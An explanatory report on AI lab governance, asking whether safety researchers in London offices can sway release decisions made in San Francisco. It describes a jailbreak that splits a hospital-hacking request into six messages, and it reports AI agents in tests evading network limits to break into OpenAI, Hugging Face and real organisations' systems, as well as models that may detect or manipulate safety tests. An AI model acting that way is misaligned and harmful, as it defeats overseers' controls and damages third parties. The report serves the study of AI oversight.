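# Whether safety researchers in satellite AI lab offices can influence deployment decisions made elsewhere

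## Where do AI companies' safety researchers work, and what is a deployment decision?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, have their headquarters in California and employ safety researchers abroad, especially in London. Safety researchers study how a model could cause harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways its makers didn't intend, and how to prevent it. Some test models before release, while others change how engineers train the next model or monitor how customers use released ones. The people with the final say over releases mostly work in a different country from the researchers based abroad.

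Suppose that a safety researcher in London is testing a new model a week before its planned release. The model refuses a direct request to write software for breaking into a hospital's computers. But when the researcher splits the request into six harmless-looking messages, the model answers each one, and the answers combine into a working attack. The researcher reports the finding to San Francisco, where executives will decide whether to release the model on schedule. They may fix the fault, postpone the launch, or release the model unchanged. Their decision will depend a good deal on how bad the fault is and on the London office's position in a company that makes its decisions eight time zones away. The office's position is harder to judge from outside.

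### London and the other offices

A satellite office is any office distant from headquarters, whatever its size. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened its first one outside the US in London in mid-2023, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. In February 2026 it announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. London then had around 30 researchers, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*. OpenAI promised that they would "own key components" of its model development, naming data, evaluation (testing what a model can and will do), alignment (getting a model to do what its makers and users intend) and reliability. It did not say how many of the 30 worked on safety.

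Researchers seem to be a minority in that office. By April 2026 OpenAI had around 200 people in London, working in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. The new office will hold 544. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports from newly filed accounts that OpenAI's UK subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and charges its research and development to the parent company. About two thirds of the subsidiary's staff costs were share awards. If those are shares in the parent, as seems likely, much of the London staff's pay depends on the success of a company whose launches they might want to delay, though the same is presumably true of their colleagues in San Francisco.

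In April 2026 Pip White, Anthropic's head for the northern part of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, wrote on LinkedIn that the company, which makes the Claude models, had more than 200 employees in London, around 60 of them AI safety researchers. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reported her numbers. The figures are round, and she gave them while promoting a new office, without defining a safety researcher. Even so, 60 people are enough to run whole lines of research without help from headquarters.

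Both companies are planning for much larger offices. Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic's new space has room for 800 people, roughly four times its London headcount. AI firms of all kinds signed leases for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. These leases are weak evidence about safety research, because the space may be for other staff, such as sales teams.

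London is not even Anthropic's largest office outside San Francisco. That is New York, where the company planned in July 2026 to double its staff to 1,000 within the year, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*. A researcher in New York also works far from headquarters, but under the same national government, and that difference matters once host-country law comes into the question. (The host country is the one where a satellite office stands.)

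Safety work is harder to find in the other European offices. When Anthropic (2026) announced an office in Milan, its sixth in Europe after London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich, it described work with Italian companies and developers. It had presented the Paris and Munich offices as centres for sales, policy and partnerships in *New offices in Paris and Munich expand European presence*. Zurich is the most likely exception, since SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as reportedly a research office, but that research may not include safety. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* that OpenAI is adding 200 jobs and an applied AI laboratory in Dublin, where it has its European headquarters. For these two companies, then, nearly all the documented cases of safety researchers in satellite offices are in London.

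OpenAI's job advertisements give some idea of what those researchers do. *Data Scientist, Safety*, a London post, involves measuring abuse of the company's products, detecting fraud and testing safeguards. *Software Engineer, Integrity Foundations* is on a new London team that builds systems to identify and respond to people who misuse OpenAI's platforms. *Researcher, Training*, also in London, is on the team that produces the flagship models. But *Researcher, Alignment Science* and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* are in San Francisco, as is *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, which involves leading a safety research team.

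Six undated advertisements are limited evidence, and OpenAI did name alignment among London's tasks in February. If the pattern holds, though, London staff work on a model mainly during training and again after customers have it, while much of the research on whether the model can be trusted happens near the people who approve its release. In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under a single new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Safety researchers in London now presumably report, a few levels up, to the same person as the colleagues who build the models.

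### DeepMind, a laboratory with its base in London

Google DeepMind doesn't fit this pattern well. According to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*, it began as an independent British company in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and its own base is still London. The article gives a worldwide staff of about 6,000 in 2025. Tech.eu put its UK staff at around 2,000, about ten times as many as OpenAI or Anthropic had in London in the spring of 2026. That figure includes all staff, not only safety researchers.

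A worried researcher at DeepMind can reach the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in the same city, while nobody in Anthropic's London office can reach Anthropic's chief executive that way. But DeepMind belongs to Google, and Google to the holding company Alphabet, and both have their headquarters in California. If headquarters means the place where the people with final say over a company's releases work, then DeepMind in London is a satellite of Google. The relationship that matters is the one between the laboratory's leaders and their parent company, and the two sides spent years negotiating over it.

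DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes the legal company behind the laboratory as a provider of research and development services to other companies in the Alphabet group. Those companies paid it £1,325 million that year, which was its entire turnover. It had no employees of its own, and other Alphabet companies directly employed the people who did the work. Google LLC, its intermediate parent, had promised in writing to support it financially for at least another twelve months. It had two directors, neither of them Demis Hassabis. Management passed information on research collaborations and compliance to both the Alphabet board and the company's directors.

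Large groups often arrange their subsidiaries this way, and a parent's letter of support is routine, so little of this suggests wrongdoing. The accounts don't establish who decides on a release. They show that a British company number, British directors' duties and a London address don't guarantee that a laboratory has a British board with independent control over the models. They also show that a researcher in London may be employed by a different company from the one the laboratory is named after. OpenAI differs on this point, because its UK subsidiary employs staff itself.

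### The parts of a deployment decision

A deployment decision is a decision to make a model available inside or outside the company, including who gets access and on what conditions. There are several such decisions, often months apart, and the finding about the six messages would matter more in some than in others.

Employees usually use a new model internally, to write code or run experiments, before any customer does. The researcher's finding matters less at this stage, because employees are unlikely to use the model to attack a hospital. A different fault, such as a tendency to delete files without permission, could matter more, because the model may be working inside the company's own systems. Internal use can have its own conditions, such as monitoring. The team in OpenAI's advertisement on alignment oversight builds tools that monitor what models do, and the company uses these tools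 both internally and externally. Internal use often has no launch date, so a researcher who objects to it may have no obvious time to say so.

The company may next give limited access to selected testers or customers. It knows who they are, can monitor their use and can cut them off. As a fallback, the London researcher could propose that the company give the model to the hospital's own security staff but withhold it from the public until someone fixes the fault.

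Public release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. Most companies keep the model on their own computers and let customers send requests to it, which lets them add a filter later. Some instead publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Nobody can take back published weights, so an objection to that kind of release has little effect unless it comes beforehand.

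A sale to a particular customer can raise questions that a public release does not. Mobile World Live reported that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted rights to deploy its models, because of concerns about domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and that the US Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk in March. The models were already on sale to others. The dispute was over who would use them and for what, which no test result could have settled. Nothing in that account indicates that London staff took part in the refusal.

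The last deployment decision is withdrawal, in which the company takes a model back or restricts what it will do. The London data scientist who measures abuse of a product is well placed to supply evidence for withdrawal, but by then customers have built the model into their work. An executive's inaction also no longer keeps the model from the public, as it did before release, so the researcher has to persuade someone to act.

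### Authority, influence and a scale for measuring them

Writers on organisations distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. If executives in San Francisco always accept a London testing team's recommendation because nobody else understands the tests, the executives have formal authority but the team has real authority, at least until they overrule it.

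Formal authority is easier to trace than real authority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned stock-market listing, lists the company's principal offices in San Francisco and sets out who chooses the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up the board's majority. Employees other than the founders will get shares that carry votes only on limited matters. A safety researcher in either London or San Francisco therefore has almost no formal authority over the company as a whole. Any influence they have over a release must come from the company's internal rules or from real authority.

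A second pair of terms applies to offices and subsidiaries. Subsidiary autonomy is a subsidiary's freedom to decide its own affairs, and subsidiary influence is its effect on decisions that headquarters makes for the whole company. The two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's promise about key components, for example, concerns autonomy, because owning a component of model development gives a team autonomy over that work. A London team could choose its own research questions for years without ever changing a launch date, while a team that runs only the tests headquarters orders might find the one result that stops a model's release.

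Influence on a deployment decision comes in degrees, and a scale of four steps makes cases easier to compare:

1. **Being heard.** Someone who can change the decision receives the finding and considers it before deciding. The decision may stay exactly as it was.
2. **Adding a safeguard.** The deployment goes ahead with a protection it would otherwise have lacked, such as a filter that reads the six messages together, or a shorter list of customers.
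3. **Delaying.** The deployment happens later than the company had planned, because of the finding.
4. **Stopping.** The company does not deploy the model in that form, or withdraws it.

The steps are ordered by how much headquarters has to give up, which doesn't always match how much the public benefits. A good filter may prevent more harm than a two-week delay before releasing the same model unchanged. A researcher can also reach different steps on different parts of one decision, for example by stopping the public release while internal use continues.

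Each step above the first requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which outsiders can seldom make. If OpenAI adds a filter after a warning from London, outsiders may credit the London team even though someone in San Francisco found the same fault that week. They can just as easily miss the team's influence. Engineers who know that the London team always tries splitting requests may fix the fault before the team sees the model, leaving no objection to record. Public evidence comes mostly from open disputes, which leave out most of this quiet influence, and from announcements by companies, which have good reason to exaggerate it. The OpenAI advertisement for a data scientist in London promises analysis that "directly informs critical decisions". If that is accurate, the analysis meets the first step, but it may not meet the other three.

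## Who can release a model or hold it back, and where do safety tests come in?

For the London researcher's finding about the six messages to change anything, someone with authority over the release has to act on it. The best public guide to who has that authority is the companies' safety frameworks, their published rules on which risks they test for and what conditions must be met before they deploy a model. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI's explicitly gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, though the board can reverse it. The company's safety advisers only make recommendations, and neither a research office nor the team that runs the tests has a say under the rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also leave these decisions to central bodies and officers.

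### From test to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of danger: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack on one hospital would probably fall short of that, so whether the researcher's finding enters this process depends on what else the model can do.

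The framework sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying such a model. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of risk, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing it. If the model in London has already reached High for cyberattacks, its refusals are among the safeguards OpenAI relies on, and a trick that gets round them is evidence that those safeguards don't work.

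Every covered model first goes through automated tests. Testers use a version that rarely refuses, to measure what the model can do for a determined attacker. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold has been crossed. The results, with any observations that affect how to read them, go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The framework does not specify who writes that report.

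The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may involve human experts or outside testers. If the model is over a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The six-message finding would belong in this second report. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions.

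Under the framework, the group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A filter that reads all six messages together fits that description much better than a month's delay. Under OpenAI's rules, the group should therefore favour adding a safeguard, the second step on the four-step scale of influence, over delaying or stopping.

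The chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". Even if an objection from London convinced every member of the group, the model could still be released on schedule.

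The board, which sits above the chief executive, has a Safety and Security Committee. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February, OpenAI (2025) wrote that this committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. But in the framework, dated two months later, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the board can reverse a decision or order a new course. In both versions, directors hold the power to overrule, and they probably see test results only in summary.

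Competition can also weaken a tester's case. If another developer releases a model with the same dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even so, another developer's launch could lower the standard for a model that a London team had tested, without any new evidence about that model.

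### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Test results at Anthropic used to have more automatic consequences than they do now. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under such a rule, one test result could in principle trigger a pause.

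Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if its competitors don't. It reasons that if one careful developer pauses, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. This argument has some force, but under it a researcher who finds a serious fault may have to show that holding back the model would make the world safer even if competitors continued developing theirs.

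The central document is now Anthropic's Risk Report, which describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place, and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risk. A test result is one piece of evidence among several in that argument. This probably makes it harder for a tester to force a pause, but the report can also include findings that don't correspond to any threshold.

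Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final deployment decisions together, and staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer. This arrangement has probably survived, since Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar to the previous ones. It includes a safety official in the final decision, which OpenAI's rules do not.

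Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can elect most of the board, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. An outside review gives them information that management has not prepared. The trustees can't use these powers to hold back a model, but they could replace directors they had lost confidence in.

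Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matters most to researchers in London because of the laboratory's size there. Its February 2025 version required corporate bodies to approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Its three examples were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council, joined by "and/or". The framework therefore did not specify whether DeepMind's councils could hold back a model that Google wanted to release.

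### Offices, regions and missing risk owners

One OpenAI document does give a regional subsidiary a role. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. It gives the subsidiary's board oversight of large-scale risks "for EU purposes". The Irish directors also receive material changes to the framework, but it doesn't set out what they could do if they disagreed with headquarters in San Francisco. For details of who approves a deployment, it refers to the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach on the day it published the new document. The Irish board's role rests on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the UK is outside the EU, so researchers in London gain nothing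 from it directly.

They may gain more from two other provisions. Under the newer document, a risk is serious if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far lower than thousands of casualties, and an attack on a large hospital might reach it. OpenAI must also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. A tester who can show that one of those conditions has occurred has a stronger case than one who only thinks the model is too dangerous, because the company named the condition in advance.

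Most companies' rules give safety researchers less to rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight, was 20%. A company that adopted all the best governance practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%, so stronger rules were already in use, but no company had combined them.

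The companies scored especially low on risk ownership, with a median of zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as important as a pause, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. A researcher at such a company may not know whom to persuade, and no particular person has to answer their objection.

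These scores measure what companies wrote down. A company may have a strong risk officer whom its framework never mentions, or a detailed framework that managers ignore. The scoring also required judgment, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published new rules since. A clear rule doesn't necessarily help a tester. OpenAI's framework is fairly clear about who decides, and under it the advisers can't block a release.

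### How running the tests can confer influence

Testers can still gain real authority, because executives depend on them for information and they have some choice over what to measure. The London researcher found the fault by splitting a request into six parts, a test nobody had ordered. The chief executive never hears about a danger that nobody tests for. Testers' freedom to choose what to measure matters more because most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. At OpenAI this freedom is limited, since the Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of possible harm that the tests have to cover.

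Testing also takes time, so whoever says how much testing is needed affects the launch date. If finding out whether a model helps with laboratory work requires a study with real scientists, a team that insists on the study is in effect asking for a delay of weeks. OpenAI favours automated tests in its framework partly because it releases models more often than before. Quick tests can cover more models, but they also remove the testers' most common reason for asking headquarters to wait. The slower deep dive is still available, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to request one.

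Someone then has to summarize the results in a report, because an executive won't read thousands of test conversations. The writer could describe the six-message attack as one of forty ways around the model's refusals, or as proof that the main protection against cyberattacks fails whenever a user is patient. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they would probably lead to different decisions.

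All this influence depends on how the company divides the work between offices. If researchers in London run the test and a colleague in San Francisco writes the summary, the colleague chooses what to emphasize and answers the executives' questions. OpenAI promised its London researchers ownership of "key components" of evaluation, but owning a test gives them less influence if they don't help write the report. The test team may lose further control over the evidence as models do more of the work. In its policy, Anthropic already anticipates AI systems that carry out much of the research behind a risk assessment and might manipulate the evidence.

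People who hold the evidence can also fail to see what it means. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so for two months nobody could have used it to argue for a pause.

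### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how little influence testers have when executives fix the launch date first. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before testing had begun. The testers did their evaluations in one week, despite complaints from some employees. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure to hurry, and one told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

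A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but thought a week was enough to complete the work. In April he had raised the problem with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and had human testers ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results.

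The fallback gave the testers a way to stop the newest version without cancelling the launch, but it did not give them more time. Executives may find a fallback easier to accept than a delay. The testers got it because someone asked weeks ahead and could speak to the chief technology officer. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. The employees expected the model to pass, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with a bad result in the final days.

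### Weeks of delay for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It based this on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. A model at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training.

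Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account of the slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other research were still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much the test results alone would have slowed the work.

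Even so, this was a bigger concession to safety evidence than anything in the GPT-4o account. The burden of proof may partly explain the difference. OpenAI treated its failure to rule out the Critical level as reason enough to act, so the testers did not have to prove that Astra was dangerous. If the rule had been that a model goes ahead unless someone demonstrates harm, the same few days of testing might have changed nothing. A London team with an incomplete finding would have much more influence under the rule OpenAI used in August.

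OpenAI's response was still milder than its framework seemed to require. The 2025 text required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI paused the activities that fell short of its new requirements but let some training and testing of Astra continue. The new requirements may have been the specified safeguards, in which case OpenAI followed its rule. But the company was writing them while deciding how much work could continue, and the advisers who might have objected had no power to stop it.

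Before the release, OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. It had released the model by 22 September, less than seven weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the launch called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and the first at the Critical level. The tests led to stronger safeguards and contributed to a delay in training, but they did not stop the release.

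Testing continued after the release. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, saying that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and now included the model's results on the new versions. Such results can support restricting or withdrawing a model later, but they come too late to affect the decision to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six days later, proposed making some of the safety argument much earlier, in structured documents prepared before the company continues any frontier training run of the kind it had paused in August. Researchers who write these documents could influence a model months before anyone sets a launch date, and OpenAI's London office works on training. So far the proposals are guidelines, and the company is still working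 on a framework to put them into effect.

### What outsiders can see of the evidence

Outsiders see only part of the evidence behind a release. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports online but removes some details, such as those about its training methods, and it aims to have independent outside parties review the reports. The company can't be sure that its tests will find every danger. It expects to keep meeting its standard on sabotage by its models but doesn't guarantee this, because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests. Checks can also come late. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and got into the working systems of real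 organisations.

A safety researcher in London may know of weaknesses that outsiders can't see in the company's published report, so an internal objection can add information that no other source provides. But if the company's methods might miss a serious danger, its safety researchers will often have only a suspicion to offer. An executive with a launch date can answer that the tests found nothing. The researcher's best reply is that the tests might have missed the danger, which is true but doesn't settle whether to launch.

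OpenAI has started to bring outside assessors into the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first, and lists arrangements that include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and a dispute procedure. An employee who can talk to an assessor can also share a finding with someone who doesn't report to the chief executive. How much that helps the London office probably depends on whether the assessors talk to people there or only to the teams around them in San Francisco.

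### A test of who can say no

Advice, audits and published warnings do not count as control in *Who Can Say No?*. Rosenbacke and colleagues reserve the word for people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action while that still makes a difference, and who have to answer for it if they fail to. They ask every AI company to state publicly who inside it can stop a system. An adequate answer has four parts:

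1. **A named decision owner**, meaning a person with defined authority who must explain the decision afterwards.
2. **A date** on which the arrangement took effect or will do so.
3. **A number** that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
4. **A stop** that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or an admission that neither has happened.

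OpenAI does fairly well on the first part, because its framework identifies the chief executive, Sam Altman, as the person responsible for a release. But he can designate someone else, and the August announcements about Astra list only the company as their author. OpenAI passes the second part because its framework and announcements are dated.

OpenAI does worse on numbers. It gave the length of its training pause and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It did not say how often the Safety Advisory Group had objected to a release, or how often the chief executive had changed a decision as a result. Rosenbacke and colleagues value the second figure most, and it would also be the most useful for judging whether the group's advice affects decisions.

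In August, OpenAI halted training for two weeks. This shows that the company's leaders can interrupt their own work, at considerable cost, but not that anyone below them can. Staff come closest to having that power under a rule in the new monitoring system. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This leaves little time to consult executives. It could even favour a distant office, since people in London are at work at ten in the morning, when it is two in San Francisco. However, the rule covers work inside the company and gives nobody a say over a public release.

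Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the person who challenges a decision should not have pay or promotion that depends on it going through. Much of the pay at OpenAI's UK subsidiary comes as share awards, so the London researcher would probably not meet this condition, and neither would most colleagues in California. They also want only an independent supervisor to know who raised a challenge, so that a junior person can object without suffering for it. That protection might matter more in a small office, where colleagues can easily guess who complained.

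The test counts open challenges, so it misses faults that engineers fix in advance because they expect the London office to look for them. A company could also raise its count by recording trivial objections and accepting them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn against treating a count of stops as a score. Their test is more useful for identifying companies that have no answer than for ranking those that do.

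California law gives companies a reason to follow the safety rules they publish. Stelling and colleagues explain that it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If OpenAI's chief executive approved a release against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, that alone would probably not be a violation, because the company's published rules allow it.

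## How much do the overseas laboratories of multinational companies decide?

AI companies' rules give the final decision on a release to people at headquarters, so a safety team in London has to rely on real authority, meaning influence that the rules don't record. Business researchers have studied much the same problem in older industries since at least the 1980s, mostly by questioning the managers of foreign subsidiaries. Their findings suggest that an overseas unit gets a say in its parent's decisions mainly when it has technical skills that the parent needs and would struggle to replace. Good results and persistent lobbying seem to achieve much less on their own.

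### What surveys of subsidiaries measure

To measure subsidiary autonomy, researchers usually give subsidiary managers a list of decisions and ask to what extent they can make each one without headquarters. *Foreign Subsidiary Management in the Contemporary Multinational Enterprise* (Andrews, 2021) sets out the most common lists. One of them, from Nobel and Birkinshaw (1998), deals with laboratories. It includes the direction of research, the choice of new projects, the research budget, hiring and firing, salaries, and cooperation with outside organisations.

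OpenAI's London researchers could score high on that list, but no item on it concerns the parent company's own plans. Their score would be the same whether executives in San Francisco postponed launches at their request or never read their reports.

To measure an office's influence, researchers have to ask about headquarters' decisions rather than the office's autonomy. An office can even score high on autonomy because people at headquarters care little about its work and leave it alone.

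Managers' answers can also mislead. The head of a subsidiary may overestimate its freedom because headquarters has not yet had a reason to overrule it. Other managers take freedom that nobody gave them, and may not want to say so in a questionnaire. Asking headquarters as well would help, but few researchers seem to do it. Andrews found 33 studies that measured both autonomy and whether a subsidiary shared its parent's goals. To measure shared goals, 26 of them asked only the subsidiary, five asked only headquarters, and two asked both. The link between goals and autonomy didn't differ detectably between these groups. That is mildly reassuring, though seven studies are few to compare with 26.

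A subsidiary's overall autonomy score can be a poor guide to how much its laboratory decides. Andrews compared studies that measured autonomy in general with studies that measured it in a single function, such as marketing or research. Subsidiaries that adapted more to their local market tended to have more autonomy in general (a correlation of 0.19 across 18 studies) but less in the single functions (−0.26 across six). Andrews suggests that companies may keep central control of core functions, such as research and product development, and leave much of the rest to the subsidiary. If so, a manager could truthfully report that an office has a great deal of freedom even if its laboratory has very little.

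### Autonomy, performance and distance

*Subsidiary autonomy and subsidiary performance* (Geleilate, Andrews and Fainshmidt, 2020) combined the results of 94 studies covering 23,337 foreign subsidiaries. Subsidiaries with more autonomy generally performed better, though not under all conditions. This gives a parent company a self-interested reason to leave an overseas laboratory alone. It doesn't show whether the laboratory can influence the rest of the company, because the analysis measured the subsidiaries' performance, not their effect on the parent's decisions.

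Individual studies sometimes find no benefit from autonomy. Kawai and Strange (2014), in *Subsidiary autonomy and performance in Japanese multinationals in Europe*, found that subsidiaries' perceived autonomy did not directly improve their performance. This autonomy helped more where technology was changing quickly and unpredictably, as it is in AI, and where the parent had sent more of its own staff to the subsidiary.

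Andrews then pooled 131 studies from 1986 to 2020, covering 31,017 subsidiaries, to find out what makes headquarters grant autonomy. The correlations in the table below can range from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that subsidiaries with more of a given feature tended to have less autonomy.

| Feature | Average correlation with autonomy | Studies | Subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules and procedures | −0.18 | 24 | 4,251 |
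| Social contact and cooperation with headquarters and other units | −0.18 | 23 | 4,206 |
| Frequent communication with headquarters | −0.14 | 15 | 3,189 |
| Fast-changing or uncertain industry | −0.08 | 37 | 10,527 |
| Geographic distance from headquarters | −0.02 (may be zero) | 11 | 1,835 |
| Size of the subsidiary | 0.01 (may be zero) | 94 | 20,018 |

These links are weak. A correlation of −0.18 means that differences in formal rules account for about 3% of the differences in autonomy. The links also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so an average may describe few actual companies.

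In Andrews's data, faraway subsidiaries had about as much freedom as nearby ones, on average. Being eight time zones from San Francisco probably doesn't determine how much freedom OpenAI's London office has over its own work, but it may affect how much anyone at headquarters listens to it. Andrews didn't measure that, though economic models of authority give reasons why a warning might lose force on its way to headquarters.

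The figures on contact are more awkward for a safety team, because subsidiaries that communicated often with headquarters had less autonomy. Frequent contact may lead headquarters to interfere more, or headquarters may contact a laboratory more often when it already makes the decisions. In either case, a researcher who wants to change a launch date needs that contact, and should probably accept some loss of freedom to get it. A London team that protects its independence by staying out of headquarters' meetings could produce excellent research and have no effect on releases.

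Andrews tested the main explanations together in one statistical model and found that subsidiaries had more autonomy if they carried out more functions or had performed well in the past. Subsidiaries that shared headquarters' goals had slightly less autonomy, although one would expect headquarters to trust them more. Perhaps managers who agree with headquarters have less reason to ask for freedom, or perhaps the companies that control their subsidiaries most closely also teach them the company's goals most thoroughly.

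### When headquarters needs a subsidiary's technology

The best evidence on influence comes from Mudambi, Pedersen and Andersson (2014). *How subsidiaries gain power in multinational corporations* uses data from 2,107 foreign-owned subsidiaries in seven European countries to study how a subsidiary with power over a particular function gains power over the parent's strategy. It separates technological functions, such as research and production, from business functions, such as sales, marketing and purchasing.

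Technological power led to strategic power, while power over business functions alone led to much less. Subsidiaries with both had the most strategic power, because each strengthened the other. *How Subsidiaries Can Gain Power in Multinational Corporations*, a summary of the research in strategy+business, reports that the senior executives who answered the survey at technologically strong subsidiaries had a say in mergers, acquisitions and entry into new markets. Those at subsidiaries focused on sales or marketing took over tasks from other units but didn't influence the parent company's direction.

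Mudambi and colleagues explain the result by dependence. If a parent needs a skill that only one subsidiary has, it can't ignore that subsidiary without hurting itself. Influence depends on how much the two sides need each other and which needs the other more. According to strategy+business, a good record was not enough to bring influence. A subsidiary could do its job well for years and still be easy to replace.

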